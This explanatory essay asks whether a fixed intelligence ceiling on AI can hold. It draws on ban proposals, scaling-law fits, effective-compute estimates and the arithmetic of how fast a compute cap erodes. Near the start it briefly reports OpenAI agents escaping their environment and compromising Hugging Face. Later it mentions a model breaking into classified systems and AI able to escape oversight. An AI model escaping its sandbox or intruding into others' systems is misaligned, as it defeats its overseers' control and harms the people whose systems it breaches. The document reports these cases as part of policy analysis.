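# Can there be a fixed ceiling on AI intelligence when compute, data and algorithms all improve?

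## What an intelligence ceiling is and who has proposed one

An intelligence ceiling is a level of general AI capability that no system is allowed to exceed. It would ban some models altogether, however careful their developers are and however cheap the models become to make, whereas most existing or proposed AI rules govern how a developer builds, tests or sells a model. Campaigners have asked for such a limit since at least 2025, and executives at OpenAI began asking for versions of it in the autumn of 2026.

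Until then the laboratories had talked mostly about speed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring (making AI systems pursue what people intend, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) paired his remark with an incident from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

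Limiting the level of AI intelligence came up a few weeks later at The Curve, an invitation-only conference held in Berkeley, California, on October 2–4. According to Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve*, the organisers' page, it brings together people from frontier laboratories, government, academia, think tanks and the press. The journalist Casey Newton, who attended, reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) that he heard several speakers say we may want to limit how intelligent a future system can become, which might amount in practice to a ban on superhuman AI. He could not name them because the sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The speakers gave few details, and Newton's column leaves open whether any of them worked for a laboratory. The column is good evidence that the idea had become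 respectable at the conference, but it does not show that any company had adopted it.

In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed common limits tied partly to how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They did not name a level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

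Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for a ban on superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME on September 23, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), from June, gives the argument at more length. He argues that engineers grow AI systems out of data and computing power and do not understand how the results work inside. He says research on control is falling behind research on capability, with no technical solution in sight for controlling systems vastly smarter than people. Even if one scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it, so he concludes that governments have to prohibit superintelligence by treaty.

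Miotti thinks such a treaty is enforceable because the supply chain is narrow and satellites can see the data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company builds the machines TSMC needs. But he concedes that algorithms will improve over the coming decade and hardware may shrink, so within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. He offers this as a reason to hurry. It is also a problem for the treaty, because even a ban signed in time would still be in force after the resources had shrunk.

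Legislators in two countries have proposed banning superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit its development in the UK and restrict its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it as a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a new federal agency to enforce a ban. Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, argues for a ban on nuclear security grounds in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He and more than 800 other prominent figures had signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely and the public consents.

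A ceiling with such an "until" clause can still be fixed in the sense that matters, provided that lifting it depends on safety or consent. It cannot rise merely because chips got cheaper or somebody found a better training method.

### How developers make a modern model

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training software, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve a numerical score called the loss, so *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes them as "grown" or "found".

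Most of the work of building a model happens in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of text and code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, measured on text it has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If the probability were one half, the loss would be ln 2, about 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these two models would have perplexities of 4 and 2. Lower is better for both measures. Pachocki regards pretraining, a single simple process, as the source of the intelligence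 in modern AI, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader might be a program that checks whether code runs, or another model that judges an answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

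Models that predict text about equally well can differ a lot in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (RL).

Running a trained model is called inference, and a developer can use more or less compute for it. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or many copies can work on a problem in parallel. With more compute, the system may solve problems that the model would get wrong in a single quick answer, even though the weights stay the same.

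Compute, data and algorithms are the three inputs to AI development. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is used to make the model, and inference compute is used to run it. Data is what the model learns from, which is text and code in pretraining and tasks that can be graded in reinforcement learning (RL). Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the network, the procedure for adjusting its weights and the way of choosing data. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance. If a laboratory finds a method that needs half the arithmetic, one data centre can do what previously took two of the same size.

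An input cap is a limit on compute, data or algorithms. Aguirre, a physicist who wants to keep smarter-than-human general AI from being built, proposes hard caps on the compute that developers may use to train and run AI systems. Such a cap is meant to limit capability as well. The main difficulty is that limiting compute does not by itself limit intelligence.

### Ceilings, speed limits, thresholds and natural bounds

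Public debate uses the word "limit" for several different ideas. If C(t) is the capability of the best system in existence at time t, an intelligence ceiling at level L requires that C(t) never exceed L. A speed limit restricts how fast C(t) may rise, but not how high. If capability starts at C₀ and may rise by at most r units a year, a developer moving at the maximum permitted pace reaches L after (L − C₀)/r years. Halving r doubles the wait, but as long as r stays above zero, the speed limit doesn't make any level permanently unreachable.

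Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explicitly called for a speed limit. Landymore (2026) reported two of his measures in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*: Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Neither measure rules out any level of capability. A far slower plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doesn't either, and superintelligence would still arrive under it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that interventions should spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

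A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers duties once a model shows it. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates dangerous abilities, with "critical" as the top rating. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, which Bilge (2026) wrote for ControlAI, recounts that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. Under a threshold, this announcement calls for work such as tightening security or running more tests, whereas under a ceiling set at the same point it would have meant a possible violation.

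There are also natural bounds, which hold whether or not anyone legislates. Text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor cannot know which name a novelist will choose for a character, so pretraining loss has a floor above zero, however much compute is used. Information theorists call this floor the entropy of the text. Nobody knows exactly where it is, and Pachocki lists the "unknown floor" among the problems with his measure. In a talk for OpenAI's forum, a researcher in information theory argued that AI policy needs more limit theorems of this sort, drawing on thermodynamics as well. Such theorems would be useful, but a floor under prediction error does not set a ceiling on what a system can do after RL and with plenty of inference compute. There is also no reason to expect a natural bound to fall near the level that worries people. Aguirre points out that artificial systems could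 run hundreds of times faster than human minds and hold far more information at once.

In practice, the kinds of man-made limit overlap. A speed limit of zero is a ceiling at today's level. A threshold that imposes a duty nobody can fulfil also works as a ceiling. Altman and Brockman's plan could become one, because it would let developers pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. If they never could, the limit would remain. Sanders asks for both a pause and a permanent prohibition. Newton's suggestions for what the speakers at The Curve might have meant also include different kinds of limit. Restricting the use of frontier models in AI research would slow progress, limiting the compute available to a system would cap an input, and forbidding the deployment of models above a certain capability would put a ceiling on what companies may release, though they could still build stronger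 models in private.

### Three tests of coherence

Calling a fixed ceiling coherent means claiming that systems can be ranked by intelligence, that someone can state a level in that ranking, and that some rule would keep systems below that level while compute, data and algorithms change.

A full ordering of systems by intelligence requires that, of any two systems, one is at least as intelligent as the other, and that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Suppose one system is better at proving theorems and another is better at negotiating. To rank them, someone has to decide how much weight to give each skill, and different weights may reverse the ranking. Without weights, one system ranks above another only when it is at least as good at everything, so many pairs cannot be ranked.

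Some definitions of the forbidden level need only this weaker kind of comparison. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks. Applying this definition doesn't require weighing skill at proving theorems against skill at negotiation, because the system has to outperform humans at both. But a ban based on it would, read literally, allow a system that far surpassed every human at 999 tasks out of a thousand and lagged at the last.

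A stated level has to be a definition that an inspector could apply to a particular system and get an answer. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours a halt, conceded on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superintelligence has no single standard definition. Miotti's wording has changed. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, he described superintelligence by its effects, as AI that could escape human oversight, threaten a country's security without anyone directing it, and destabilise relations between states. This is a different level from his other definition, because a model with superb hacking skills might go a long way towards meeting this one while failing the other on dozens of ordinary tasks. Such a model is plausible. In June Miotti cited General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security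 Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office defines the ceiling in two alternative ways. The first covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers capabilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This second threshold looks much too low for its purpose. Aguirre judged in March 2025 that general-purpose systems already matched typical humans across a wide variety of tasks. If he was right, a strict court could find that products used by millions of people are above the ceiling.

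The last test is whether the ceiling can be enforced over time. Capability can be modeled as a function of its inputs, C = f(K, D, A), where K is compute, D is data and A is the state of algorithms. A regulator who caps compute at K₀ keeps capability below L only if f(K₀, D, A) stays below L for every combination of data and algorithms that developers can obtain, now or in the future.

A proposal can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A compute cap does well on ordering and on stating a number, because operations can be counted. It is weak on the third test because of Miotti's worry that algorithms will improve. A limit on pretraining loss has similar strengths and weaknesses. Loss is a single number, at least for models that developers measure in the same way on the same text, and an inspector could check whether a model had crossed the line. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training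 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit as a way to slow AI development, but they think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build still smarter ones even with the cap in force.

A definition by effect, such as "able to escape human oversight", does name a level of a sort without needing a scale of intelligence. But an inspector who waits for a system to show that ability will act too late, so inspectors need an earlier sign that is easier to check. ControlAI's bill would restrict precursors as well as superintelligence itself, so much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a precursor.

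The crudest rule, a halt by every government to all training of new models, would nearly avoid the first two tests. Nobody would have to define intelligence or agree on a level, because the existing models would set the limit. Capability could still rise slowly, since the owners of those models could use more compute to run them. Any milder rule would let some training continue, and then it would matter how far more of one input can make up for less of another.

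## How compute, data and algorithms combine to produce capability

Whether a limit on compute, data or algorithms also limits capability depends on how the three inputs combine. A cap on compute limits capability if a model needs all three in some rough proportion, but not if enough good data and better algorithms can substitute for the missing compute. Researchers have measured the inputs' combined effect on pretraining loss much better than their combined effect on capability.

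### The scaling law for pretraining loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is a penalty for finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters predicts worse than the ideal predictor. The third is a penalty for finite training, since the network has taken a limited number of steps on a limited sample. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast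 they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations.

The published constants, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from their positions and colours on a published chart. Their fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Rounding caused part of the error. The original team had found β = 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The larger problem, which the original team later confirmed, was that their fitting program stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up.

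The first fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for their own large model, Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked the analysis and found that its advice on dividing compute between model size and data holds up.

### Why a floor belongs to one method

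Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478, or about 0.081. That penalty would stay the same if a developer added text but kept the network at that size.

| Training tokens | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 140 trillion | 0.014 | 1.913 |
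| Unlimited | 0 | 1.899 |

However much text the developer finds, the loss stays above 1.899, which is E plus the size penalty.

A cap on compute has a similar effect. Chinchilla's training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer with that budget can train a larger network on less text, or a smaller one on more, as long as 6ND stays the same. Under the corrected formula, the best split uses about 73 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's size, and the lowest loss this budget allows is about 1.97. A compute cap therefore limits performance for a developer who never changes method, and a regulator could calculate that limit in advance.

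But developers change their methods, and a new method has new constants. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future models and training approaches should try to raise the two exponents. If both rose to 0.40 and nothing else changed, the same 70-billion-parameter network, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute, would reach a loss of 1.868. The old method could not have brought that network's loss down to even 1.899 with unlimited text.

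A change of roughly this kind has already happened once, when the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaced the LSTM. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A better constant alone would have given the same ratio at both levels, so the widening gap points to a different exponent. The experiments used networks of under 30 million parameters, so the size of the gap at modern scale is an extrapolation. Most of the smaller refinements they tested, such as newer activation functions, left the exponent almost unchanged. According to *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), developers can raise α through better data and algorithms as well as better architecture, which lowers the loss at a given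 parameter count.

E, by contrast, would bound the loss of every method on that body of text if it were known exactly. But refitting the same experiments moved its estimate from 1.69 to 1.82, a shift larger than Chinchilla's entire size penalty. E also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a collection of web pages, and found an E of about 1.87, with both exponents at 0.353.

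The formula is also an approximation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it predicts poorly for runs much larger than those used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which size and data interact, which had smaller errors in most of the reported tests. For diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents, but the best mix used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data. These formulas all describe methods already tried. A regulator can use them to estimate what a budget buys today, but they don't include constants for methods that nobody has invented yet.

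### Effective compute

Researchers often combine improvements in method into a single number, M, which measures algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. If a new method needs a third of the compute to match the old one, M is 3. Effective compute is C × M, where C is the compute actually used. This is how much compute the old method would have needed to do as well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It took the same amount of training compute as the older GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

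Suppose a law freezes C at C₀. Effective compute is then C₀ × M, which passes any level X once M exceeds X/C₀. Most published estimates of M's growth are several-fold a year, with wide error bars. If M started at 1 and tripled every year, it would reach 59,049 after ten years. A developer using only the legal amount of compute could then do what once took 59,049 times as much.

Slowing progress would not necessarily end this. Suppose that efficiency rises by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second, 33% in the third, and so on, with a gain of 1/n in year n. After n years M equals n + 1, so it eventually passes any level even though progress slows every year. If the gains instead halve each year (100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5%), M never reaches 4.8. After four years M is 5 in the first case and about 4.2 in the second, and nobody could confidently tell the two apart from noisy data. So evidence that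 algorithmic progress is slowing is not by itself evidence that it has a limit.

Some kinds of efficiency clearly have a ceiling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a network's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel has an efficiency of 50%, better programming can at most double that efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to.

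Much of what people call algorithmic efficiency comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that effective compute had grown about 22-billion-fold since 2014. They attributed slightly under two-thirds of that growth to physical compute and the rest to better methods.

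Multiplying C by M assumes that a better method gives the same proportional gain at every scale, which may understate the effect of compute caps. Gundlach and colleagues put the gains from 2012 to 2023 at less than 100-fold for small training runs and about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. If that is right, M depends on C, and a developer held at a low C₀ gets only the gains available at that scale. Promising methods may also look unimpressive in small tests, so a cap could stop researchers from finding them. For these reasons, Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but thinks it relies on a very bold extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute. Even if the argument is entirely correct, it implies that M would grow more slowly under a cap, but it doesn't show that M has a maximum.

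### Complements and substitutes

Economists have a standard formula for asking how far one input can replace another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (a·C^r + (1 − a)·S^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is capability, C is compute and S is everything else, chiefly data and algorithms. The weight on compute is a, which lies between 0 and 1, and r, which can be anything up to 1, determines how easily S replaces C. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − r), the form that *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses for labour and AI capital. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other inputs, a developer who wants the same result at the lowest cost cuts the ratio of compute to the other inputs by about σ%.

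Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At one extreme, σ is zero and Y equals whichever input is smaller, so extra S is useless without extra C. At the other extreme, r = 1 and Y is a weighted sum, so a unit of S makes up for the same amount of lost compute however scarce compute has become. In between, at r = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, C^a · S^(1−a). *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed the Cobb–Douglas form for compute and scientists, then considered the general CES form as a check.

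If C is fixed at C₀ while S grows without limit, whether Y has a limit depends on r. If r is negative, S^r approaches zero, because a negative power of a large number is small. The second term then vanishes, and Y approaches (a·C₀^r)^(1/r), which simplifies to the finite value a^(1/r) · C₀. If r is positive, S^r grows without limit, and so does Y. If r is zero, Y is C₀^a · S^(1−a), which also grows without limit, though more slowly than S. Since r is negative exactly when σ is below 1, a cap on compute bounds capability if and only if the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

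When C = 1, a = 0.5 and S = 100, setting r = −1 gives Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1/0.505, or about 1.98. Setting r = 0.5 gives Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25. The table shows how Y changes as S rises.

| S | r = −1 (σ = 0.5) | r = 0 (σ = 1) | r = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550.25 |
| Without limit | Approaches 2 | No limit | No limit |

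The r = −1 column represents a familiar kind of bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm with two necessary parts, each of which adds to the total compute. Suppose each part uses 50 units. If researchers keep reducing the compute used by the second part but never improve the first, the total falls from 100 towards 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Further work on the second part then has little effect until somebody improves the first.

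The scaling law contains complements of the same kind. In the C4 fit, where α and β are equal, the two penalties add up to A/N^α + B/D^α. Raising that sum to the power −1/α gives a CES function of network size and data with r = −0.353, and therefore σ of about 0.74. Because σ is below 1, even unlimited text could not make up for a fixed network size. Effective compute is instead the product of C and M, which is the σ = 1 case. Using it therefore assumes that better methods can make up for any cap, provided that M can keep growing. Choosing either formula settles the question before any evidence is examined, so it matters which one describes capability.

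### What the result leaves out

Complementarity guarantees a bound, but the bound may be far too high to be useful. With C still at 1 and a at 0.5, setting r to −0.1 gives a σ of about 0.91. Compute and the other inputs are still complements, and the limit of Y is 0.5^(−10), or 1,024. A regulator who had proved that σ was below 1 would know that a ceiling existed, but could still see capability rise a thousandfold. The ceiling would also be hard to detect from experience, since at S = 100, Y is 7.7 in this bounded case and 10 in the unbounded Cobb–Douglas case.

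The limit, a^(1/r) · C₀, is proportional to the cap, so a regulator could in principle set it at any level by choosing the right cap. That requires knowing r precisely, because small errors in r change the limit greatly when r is near zero. Moving r from −0.1 to −0.05 raises the limit from 1,024 times the cap to more than a million times. The evidence is far less precise than that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ at about 2.6 or about zero, depending on how they specified compute, and they studied substitution in AI research, not in capability itself. There is also no reason to expect r to stay constant, since a new method can change how much compute a given ability needs, just as the Transformer changed the exponent in the scaling law.

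The derivation also lets S grow without limit while C stays fixed, but developers use compute to obtain much of S. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. Developers can also use compute to generate training data with models. The effect of a cap therefore depends on which compute it covers. A cap on each training run would still let a laboratory use unlimited compute for experiments, so S would keep rising. A cap on all of a laboratory's compute would slow S too. For instance, if S could never exceed 100 times C, the table's value of 30.25 for C = 1 and r = 0.5 would be a maximum, even though the two inputs are substitutes.

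More capable models also help researchers find more efficient algorithms, which raise capability further. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. It can continue even under a cap on training compute. Whether it speeds up or slows to a stop depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on whether people, data or experimental compute become the bottleneck.

Even if training is limited, developers can use more compute on each answer, and they can plan for this when they design the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the scaling law to a developer with separate budgets for training and inference who chooses the network size, the amount of training text and the amount of inference together. It finds that the best plan is to train on more text than the original law recommends. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that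 the move to models that reason at length before answering was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with much higher inference costs.

An older forecast shows how misleading it can be to look at compute alone. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for the Georgetown research centre CSET, used scaling trends to project how often AI-written programs would pass their tests. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million took the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would apparently buy only 80%, and a trillion dollars 90%. That curve alone looks almost like a natural ceiling, but record pass rates were already above those figures when Lohn wrote, because people had found more inventive ways of using existing models.

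### What a fixed pretraining budget yields after later training

The best direct evidence of what a fixed compute budget can yield comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing model versions and evaluated some 2,000 more, covering 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after developers' fine-tuning and RL. This is a reasonable proxy for what that much compute can yield with the methods of the time. At 10^24 FLOP, the score was 0.83 on IFEval (instruction following), 0.56 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.54 on the hardest level of MATH (competition problems).

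To test whether these limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of the expected share. On mathematics, the limit kept rising. The stable results are encouraging for anyone who wants to cap compute, but each check looked only one period ahead, usually three months, and covered only open-weight models.

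The difference between subjects is starker among models of the same size. Over the period covered by the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. These figures hold the number of parameters constant but not the compute, so some of the gain may come from training small models on far more text rather than from better methods. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by compute instead, the gains in mathematics came mostly at high compute, with little sign of improvement among models trained with less. A low compute cap might therefore limit capability more effectively than the 13-billion-parameter results suggest, which fits the finding that the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale.

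Factual knowledge appears to depend even more on model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how well 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 recalled facts. If knowledge per parameter had improved as fast as reasoning per parameter, which doubles about every three and a half months, scores at a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured trend was indistinguishable from zero. Networks seem to need a certain number of parameters to store a given number of facts, and three years of better methods have not measurably reduced that number.

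So there may be no single σ for capability. For recall of facts, size and method look like strong complements, and a limit on size would limit recall. For mathematics, better training has made up for a great deal of missing size. A system of limited size could keep improving at proofs long after its general knowledge stopped growing, and it could look up the facts it lacked.

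## Whether a fixed compute limit holds while algorithms improve

A fixed compute cap will eventually permit the models it was meant to forbid if the compute needed for their capabilities keeps falling until it drops below the cap. If some dangerous ability required at least 10^26 operations whatever the method, a cap just below that number would keep it out of reach permanently. Nobody has proved that such a minimum exists for any ability that worries people, or ruled it out. In practice, the dispute is about how fast the compute requirement falls and whether it would fall as fast with a cap in force.

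### The arithmetic of erosion

Let R be the training compute that an ability takes today, K the cap, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the ability takes R/g^t operations. That drops below the cap when

t = log(R/K) / log g

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and the ability now requires 10^27. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two, and will reach the cap after about 2.1 years. If it falls tenfold a year, it will reach the cap in one year. The table also shows other rates and a stricter cap, set 1,000 times below today's requirement.

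| Annual fall in required compute | Cap 10 times below today's requirement | Cap 1,000 times below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.56 years | 1.7 years |

Because of the logarithm, strictness buys time slowly. At threefold a year, each further tightening by a factor of ten adds the same 2.1 years. A regulator who wanted to keep the ability out of reach for 20 years would have to set the cap about 3.5 billion times below today's requirement, at roughly 3 × 10^17 operations. A single modern AI chip can do that much arithmetic in under an hour. (A regulator could instead start high and lower the cap as methods improve, but that is a different policy with difficulties of its own.)

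### Estimates of how fast the requirement falls

Ho and colleagues made the first large estimate for language models in 2024. They collected results on standard tests of text prediction from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law that treats each year of progress as extra parameters and data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold reduction per year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold).

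These figures rest on published results, not controlled experiments. If developers with big budgets also tended to have good methods, a statistical fit can attribute gains from one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this may cut the estimated total by about an order of magnitude. The correction would have a smaller effect on how long a cap lasts. Dividing the original total of 22,000-fold over eleven years by ten lowers the average annual rate only from 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold, so a cap with a tenfold margin would last 3.3 years instead of 2.5.

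Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Together, all the changes since the LSTM cut the compute 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Anyone who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress. The researchers' totals for 2012 to 2023 work out to efficiency gains of no more than 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and about 2.1-fold a year at 2023 levels of compute.

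Other estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Those based on benchmark results, unlike those based on pretraining loss, also include improvements in reinforcement learning.

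The most important trend for a compute cap is the rise in capability at a constant budget, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured directly. It grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference level and tracked how capability within each group changed over time. Capability rose at every budget compared, as the argument against a fixed cap predicts. The increase ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year depending on the budget, with a median of about 0.4. That range is very wide, and the units belong to the paper's own scale, so the numbers don't show how soon a given danger would arrive.

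A hobbyist competition called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a cleaner case, because it fixes the target and lets people change nearly everything else. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run wins. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes by the middle of 2025, a more than fifteenfold speedup, and entrants have lowered it further since. Some of the speedup came from making the chips do arithmetic faster, which doesn't reduce the number of operations and so wouldn't weaken a cap counted in FLOP. The winning recipes are also tuned to one small model and one target.

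Every estimate shows the compute needed for a given capability falling, but the rate is poorly known. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. A legislator who set a cap today could not know whether its margin would last seven months or several years.

### Which compute limits are prohibitions

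Governments have already written compute thresholds into law, but these impose duties on developers and don't limit how much compute they can use. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but may still build and sell the model. A 2023 US executive order also required developers to report large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

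American states have since filled some of the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10^26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes all three as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, which public bodies can check. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats this arrangement as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

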